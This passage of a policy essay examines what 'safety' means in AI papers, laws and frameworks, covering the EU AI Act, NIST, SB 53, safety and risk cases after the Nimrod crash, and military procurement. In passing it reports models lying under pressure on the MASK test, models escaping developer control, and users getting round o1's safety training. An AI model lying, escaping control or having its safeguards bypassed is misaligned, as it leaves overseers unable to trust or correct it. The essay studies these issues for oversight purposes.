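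Before the rebuttal, NeurIPS area chairs write an initial assessment that lists what the authors must address for the paper to have a good chance of acceptance. An area chair could use this list to ask for a more specific safety claim, such as "state in the abstract what the robot avoids and under which conditions". The authors would then have a reason to narrow the claim, and the area chair could use the list to track what they promise in reply.

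Authors could also run an automatic claim check before submission. The best small model that James and colleagues trained was off by 0.15 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. This is accurate enough to flag a suspicious sentence, but they recommend using a high score only as a prompt for closer human review. If conferences relied on such scores, authors could learn to write "our observations suggest" everywhere without improving the evidence. The check would also need a definition of what "safe" means to readers outside the field.

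Liu, Guo and colleagues, who analysed the two NeurIPS committees, propose a checklist for reviewers, learned from past reviews. A language model fills it in for each paper, so that all the reviewers see the same basic points. In a trial with 20 people, the checklist cut the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22, measured against the original NeurIPS order. They build the list from objections that reviewers already make and that someone can settle by reading the paper. A reviewer can't find out from the paper whether people run in a particular warehouse. If past reviewers rarely asked what "safe" meant, the learned checklist would probably not include that question.

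A conference could require authors who call something safe or guaranteed to state what harm they mean, under which conditions the claim holds, and how often it may fail. Experience with existing checklists suggests that many would answer carelessly. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) studied the published checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, they judged 45% of the explanations for a "no" to be poor or in bad faith, often because they were very short or empty. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions. They also report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, though some papers on language processing may carry little risk.

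Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length for explanations and closer scrutiny of stated risks. A minimum length might just produce longer evasions. A question that requires a number or a named condition would be harder to evade, and a reviewer could compare the answer with the abstract in a minute.

Conferences could also follow IEC 61508 in making review stricter as the stakes rise. NeurIPS can already send papers to ethics specialists, and it could similarly ask a safety engineer to comment on papers that claim safety for vehicles, medical devices or robots that work near people. For the warehouse paper, a short comment that people do run in warehouses would be enough to make the authors reconsider the abstract, and the engineer would not need to recheck the proof. The main difficulty would be finding the engineers, since conferences already struggle to find enough good reviewers.

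A broader argument about terms needs its own venue. Lipton and Steinhardt wanted conferences to publish more critical writing, and NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) now have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting a new method. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used a language model to classify 191 of these papers and found that three quarters proposed changes to an existing practice, so the tracks seem open to complaints about how authors use "safe". The sample leaves out withdrawn papers and papers rejected without review, so it may not represent all submissions.

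A position paper can give reviewers something to cite when they object to a claim, which helps a junior reviewer facing a well-known author, though it doesn't change the wording of anyone else's abstract. The same study made an informal comparison with influential earlier work, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and found that papers that changed the field's direction usually gave other researchers something to use, such as a benchmark or a set of proposed experiments. For safety claims, this could be a one-page form for stating the harm, the conditions and the tolerated failure rate, with examples filled in for a few published papers.

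## What the differences in meaning cost policymakers

Officials usually encounter safety claims in a company's framework, a tender or a briefing, and must decide whether each claim satisfies a law or policy. Those laws and policies use "safety" in different senses, so a claim that satisfies one may be irrelevant to another.

### What official texts mean by safety

Five texts show the range: the European Union's AI Act; its code of practice for general-purpose AI models; the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); California's SB 53; and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the science for governments.

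| Text | Key term | What it covers | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | "Safety component" | Parts with a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property | Engineering |
| NIST framework (2023) | "Safe" | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | Engineering, without a tolerable level |
| EU code, safety and security chapter (2025) | "Systemic risk" | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Catastrophe and misuse |
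| SB 53 (2025) | "Catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Catastrophe |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "Safety" | Any harm from misuse or malfunction | The widened sense |

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". In the pressure vessel example, a network that decides when to close the valve fulfils a safety function, and a network that runs the plant also qualifies if its failure could burst the vessel. Either would count as high-risk if European law on pressure equipment required an outside body to assess the product. The Act also classes uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, where the main concern is people's rights, so a high-risk system need not endanger anyone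 in the engineers' sense.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the vessel.

In NIST's voluntary framework, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". NIST took this wording from an ISO/IEC document. The wording resembles Guide 51 but does not mention tolerable risk. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

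The safety and security chapter of the EU code applies only to the most advanced models. It lists four risks that developers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers propose their own criteria for accepting these risks.

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law for large developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, so it would exclude the 500 psychotic breakdowns a year in the earlier chatbot example, however strong the evidence against the chatbot. Developers must also report some less destructive events, such as a death or injury after they lose control of a model.

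The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest definition, in which a safe system is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This covers accidents and attacks but leaves out severity. Suppose one system has a 1% chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 10,000. The second is less likely to cause harm, so on a literal reading it is safer, even though its expected death toll is 10 a year, compared with 0.01 for the first. The report's glossary defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, as Guide 51 does, and by that definition the second system is riskier.

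### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre's stated priorities were demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

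The British institute's new name gives a better idea of what it leaves out than the old one did, but it doesn't match the engineers' distinction either. The institute still studies models that escape their developer's control without any attacker, which is a safety problem under the intent-based test of Lin and colleagues. An official who looked only at the name might send a question about accidental failures elsewhere.

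### A test score used as a limit on risk

A developer or an official can mistake a test score for an acceptable level of risk. This mistake is documented among developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, xAI sets the thresholds in its risk framework by scores on public benchmarks, and another developer, Magic, also uses benchmark thresholds. In the August 2025 version of xAI's framework, a model passed the company's loss-of-control criterion if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The criterion includes no estimate of how often such lies would lead to a loss of control, or of how much damage would follow.

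It is conjecture that an official has approved a dangerous system because of such a score. But SB 53 gives the scores more weight by requiring large developers to publish their thresholds and follow their own frameworks. As a result, California may end up enforcing a threshold that a company chose.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, shows how much reasoning a score needs behind it. One of its sample tests asks whether a model can answer more than half of a set of questions about developing biological weapons. To conclude from a low score that the model cannot help terrorists build one, a developer would have to support five further claims:

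1. A model that fails the test could not carry out the real task.
2. The model still fails after extra training on the test tasks.
3. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
4. The model will stay incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
5. The people who designed the test are about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm.

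A score reported alone supports none of these. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a model can pass current evaluations and still be unsafe. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, where users found ways around the safety training within days of release.

Scores are more useful for deciding when to add safeguards than for showing that a model doesn't need them. They are fairly easy to measure, and a company can commit in advance to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain score. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had crossed such a threshold.

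Numbered levels could mislead officials in a similar way. Feakins and colleagues see developers' capability levels as a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels (SILs). But in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, AI Safety Level 3 meant that a model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse and needed matching safeguards. Unlike SIL 3, it had no range of permitted failure rates. A buyer who knew only the engineering scale might take "Safety Level 3" as a measure of the product's reliability. This danger is hypothetical, but a sentence in the tender documents explaining the difference would remove it.

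### How "risk cases" reached an international report

Policymakers who borrow a method from engineering may adopt the name without the conditions that made the method work. The best-documented example is the "risk case", which originated with the loss of an RAF Nimrod.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturers had written a safety case for it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that 40% of the risks in that document were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed.

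In his official review, published in October 2009, Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep using safety cases but have the armed forces or their regulator write them instead of paying a contractor. Each one should be short, cover the aircraft's whole life, and draw on the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He also wanted to rename the safety case the "risk case", as a reminder that such documents "are about managing risk, not assuming safety".

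The ministry refused to rename the safety case a "risk case". Its replies appear in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an audit of the regulator that the ministry set up after the review. The ministry thought that "name changes will add confusion" and that it could achieve the purpose without one. It accepted most of the substance, at least in principle. Named officers would own each safety case while the aircraft was in service, and front-line staff would help maintain it, though industry would still supply the first version. For military aviation, the ministry even accepted Haddon-Cave's definition of a risk case, but kept the name "safety case".

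Haddon-Cave seems to have been satisfied with the ministry's response. In a statement that December, he welcomed its acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including "a new approach to Safety Cases" (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). The ministry rejected the other four, including the renaming. The new rules were in place by 2012. The auditors found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but they did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter.

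Fifteen years after the review, Clymer and colleagues applied the term "risk case" to AI. They correctly reported that Haddon-Cave wanted to turn safety cases into risk cases so that evaluators would look for possible failures, but they proposed using both. A developer would submit a safety case, outside experts would submit a risk case against it, and an evaluator would decide after considering the two, as if the AI system were "on trial". Ideally, the two sides would have several exchanges and meet in person, as experts do when they advise the American drug regulator. Regulators could also pay for the outside work, so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

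In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* reduced this to one sentence. After noting that a safety case may leave out important risks, it offers as one remedy a review alongside "risk cases produced by a red team of third-party experts". The passage cites the paper by Clymer and colleagues but leaves out the exchanges between the two sides, the funding, and the Nimrod. The remedy is presented to governments as an option, not a recommendation. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the 2026 edition that the report does not make specific policy recommendations.

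Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. The ministry rejected only the name, and adopted much of what Haddon-Cave meant by it. He did want a single document for each type of aircraft, but that document was to be a reformed safety case. Neither his recommendations nor the ministry's replies deal with a second document written by opponents, so the report passed on a new proposal under a name already used for a different idea, rather than a method the ministry had tried and found wanting.

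Any harm from the documented change in meaning is conjecture. A regulator who asked for a "risk case" could receive a retitled safety case from a British defence contractor and an argument against the safety case from an AI researcher. The regulator might also hire outsiders and give them too little access. Haddon-Cave complained about consultants who wrote safety cases for aircraft they had perhaps never visited, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had trouble finding out even what "internal deployment" meant.

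The proposal is still good. Haddon-Cave recommended the engineer Tim Kelly's list of common faults in safety cases, which includes a shortage of people with the skill to challenge the argument. Regulators who want that challenge could call the document a counter-case and write the funding and access into the rules.

### Other borrowed methods

Khlaaf's 2023 paper gives a more technical example, failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. The method works well for random hardware failures, but AI researchers have proposed it for machine learning models, whose failures are systematic and often arise from how the whole system behaves. Khlaaf argues that it then misses the design problems that matter most. Engineers who use it for hardware normally make it part of a wider assessment of the system, but someone who borrows only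 the worksheet may not know that.

Clymer and colleagues also disagree with Feakins and colleagues about whether regulators should set fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn their guidance on safety cases into "hard standards" wherever they can, because inspectors can apply such standards more objectively. They cite an aviation standard that requires a navigation system to place the aircraft within ten nautical miles of its true position with a specified reliability. Feakins and colleagues reply that fixed rules would undo the goal-setting style of regulation that safety cases are part of.

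Aviation uses both kinds of rule, so policymakers need not choose only one. A rule may, however, stay in force after the reason for it no longer holds. Clymer and colleagues reduce this risk by asking regulators to state the argument behind each rule. For example, if a rule assumes that a model cannot copy itself to other computers, the regulator knows to revisit the rule once a model can.

### Which harms does the claim cover?

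"Systemic risk" has two official meanings that hardly overlap, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns in its glossary. In the report, systemic risks come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". In the AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent is therefore a clear systemic risk under the Act but not in the report. If companies gradually stop training junior staff because they have AI, that is a systemic risk in the report, but it would be hard to tie to a particular model's capabilities, as the Act requires. An official who copied a finding about systemic risk from the report into a legal memo would change its meaning.

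Companies' frontier safety frameworks also cover fewer harms than the word "safety" suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares 12 frameworks and finds that most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous models. Only NVIDIA's and Cohere's list discrimination. The report adds that unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent receive less emphasis than other risks. A ministry that buys software for sorting job applications would learn very little about that software from the developer's framework.

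These gaps are documented, but the claim that officials overlook them because of the word "safety" is an argument. Lin and colleagues make this argument about the boundary between safety and security. They expect imprecise terms to lead to the wrong rules, because accidents call for testing before release, while attacks call for cybersecurity standards and plans for responding to a breach.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes a small slip of this kind. It introduces "safety analysis" as the way engineers trace how the failure of one part could endanger a whole aircraft or reactor, but its AI example is about how security practices around training data affect the model's security. A reader who followed the example would investigate tampering and might never ask what happens when the data are wrong but nobody has tampered with them.

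### Khlaaf and Myers West on defence

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make the most serious accusation about the word in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that loose talk of AI safety lets armed forces adopt AI systems at levels of risk that they would not accept from other equipment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A risk threshold states how much danger to life a society will accept. The thresholds for nuclear plants and defence systems grew out of risk analyses made during the Cold War.
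2. Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI.
3. AI companies and organisations concerned with AI safety have filled the gap. They defend their own risk tolerances by pointing to an arms race with other countries and to speculative risks of extinction.
4. In doing so they replace established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, which Khlaaf and Myers West call "safety revisionism".
5. Armed forces can then adopt general-purpose models that have not met the thresholds for other defence systems, which makes the country less secure.

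They conclude that such models should go through the same assurance as other safety-critical and defence systems, and that the public should have a say in how much harm is acceptable.

American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident that damages the reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI developers' frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the approaches used in aviation and nuclear power. Their absence matters, according to the 2025 edition, because when a regulator sets a limit, a body accountable to the public decides what risk is acceptable, and outside experts can see what it decided.

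It is less clear that missing numbers mean lower standards. A company can have a strict rule without a number, such as Meta's rule not to release a model that reaches its "high" risk level. The 2025 edition also attributes the lack of numbers to the difficulty of estimating the risks, not to vocabulary. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that an engineer who can't estimate the risk of a weapon system normally has to restrict its use until she can.

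It is also hard to show that differences in meaning caused the change, and the link has so far been argued but not documented. A general who fears that a rival will field AI first has a reason to accept more risk, whatever researchers mean by safety. Separating the two causes would require procurement files showing that an official accepted a benchmark result or a company's framework in place of the usual assessment.

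Concern about extinction doesn't always lead to looser limits, either. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators allow lower probabilities for worse outcomes, and reproduces an aviation chart that does this with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. However, Feakins and colleagues point out that extinction seems infinitely severe, which makes even a negligible probability of it unacceptable. The British test of grossly disproportionate cost avoids this problem. Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is stronger against people who use the risk of extinction to argue for faster military adoption than against those who use it to argue for caution.

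Armed forces have always accepted more danger than airlines, but they can still record who accepted it and why. The MAA External Audit Panel confirmed that, after the Nimrod review, British military aviation adopted a common chart for rating risks to life and made named officers responsible for those risks. A commander may still send an aircraft out at high risk, but others will know who made the decision.

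An AI model could go through the same process. Suppose a model that summarises intelligence reports names the wrong building in one in 200 reports. The officer responsible would need to know how often analysts catch the mistake and what happens when they don't. A benchmark that tests whether the model refuses to discuss weapons measures neither, and in a military setting a refusal might itself be a dangerous failure.

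### Two standards for two kinds of risk

Standards bodies may also duplicate work because they define the same word differently. The best example is "risk" rather than "safety". ISO and IEC's 2023 guidance on managing AI risk builds on ISO's general risk management standard, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under that definition, losing customers to a competitor is a risk. The AI Act instead uses the definition in Guide 51, which covers only harm.

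The European Commission's research centre compared the international AI standards with the EU's AI Act and found that the standards mostly covered risks to the organisation rather than to the people a system affects. European standards bodies therefore began writing a separate risk management standard for the Act. The Commission later proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, largely because the supporting standards were late.

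The separate standard and the delay are both documented, but how much of the delay came from terminology is conjecture, since the committees also had to agree on many technical subjects. The second standard was needed to cover injuries, because a company can manage threats to its own objectives very well and still sell a product that injures people. The avoidable problems arise when companies and officials believe that one standard covers both the threats and the injuries.

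Khlaaf identifies a related confusion between risk management and risk assessment. Risk management is an organisation's continuing process for handling all its risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, falls under it. A risk assessment examines what a particular system could do. A risk management certificate is not evidence that anyone has assessed the risks of the product on sale.

### The case for a broad word

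A narrow definition of safety also has drawbacks. If governments had limited the term to injury and property damage, discussions of AI safety would have excluded discrimination and manipulation. Fearnley and Habli note that broader words for harm can draw attention to neglected kinds of suffering.

Governments also had to act before anyone could estimate the risks. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive first. A broad word like "safety" lets them start with modest duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting incidents, and add numerical limits when they know more. The safeguards that developers added in 2025 are some evidence that even frameworks without numerical limits can change what companies do.

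The broad meaning of "safety" has also helped people with different worries work together. The international reports cover malicious use, accidents and effects on society, and their contributors include researchers who disagree about which matters most. The British government commissioned the reports, and their secretariat is in the AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. An institute with "security" in its name therefore supports a report with "safety" in its title. Lin and colleagues want a strict distinction between the two words, but they accept that a broad use of "AI safety" can suit public debate and high-level policy.

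It is hard to tell how much of this cooperation depended on the word "safety". Governments worried by the rapid progress of chatbots might have met just as readily under the heading of "AI risk". The argument for a broad term is convincing for the title of a summit or an institute, which is meant to attract participants, but much less so for a clause that a court will have to apply. Legislators seem to have understood this, since the AI Act and SB 53 attach their main duties to narrower terms that each law defines. Problems arise mostly when someone takes a claim from a text that uses "safety" broadly and puts it in a legal text without checking what the claim covers.

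### Questions to ask of a safety claim

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer messages from public housing tenants. The supplier writes that its product is safe because it refuses 98% of harmful requests and the company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. An official could ask five questions about this claim.

1. **Which harm?** The refusal rate is about tenants who ask for something dangerous. The city's worst case is a tenant who reports a smell of gas at night and gets a reply about office hours.
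2. **Which system?** The certificate covers the way the company manages AI. The official needs results for the version of the chatbot on offer, with its filters and its link to the emergency line, and a promise of new tests if the supplier changes the model.
3. **Which setting?** Tenants write in several languages, misspell words and may not know that the smell is gas. Test messages in tidy English would say little about them.
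4. **What evidence?** If the chatbot passes on all 300 realistic test messages about gas, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. With 200 such reports a year, it might miss two.
5. **Who checked?** Outside checks are still uncommon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds few external assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks, and no standardised audits. The city could have its own gas engineers write the test messages and keep them from the supplier until the day of the test.

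The supplier can answer most of these questions, but it can't decide whether two missed gas leaks a year are acceptable. If the city decides they aren't, it can ask for a much larger test, or send every message that mentions gas or a strange smell straight to a person.
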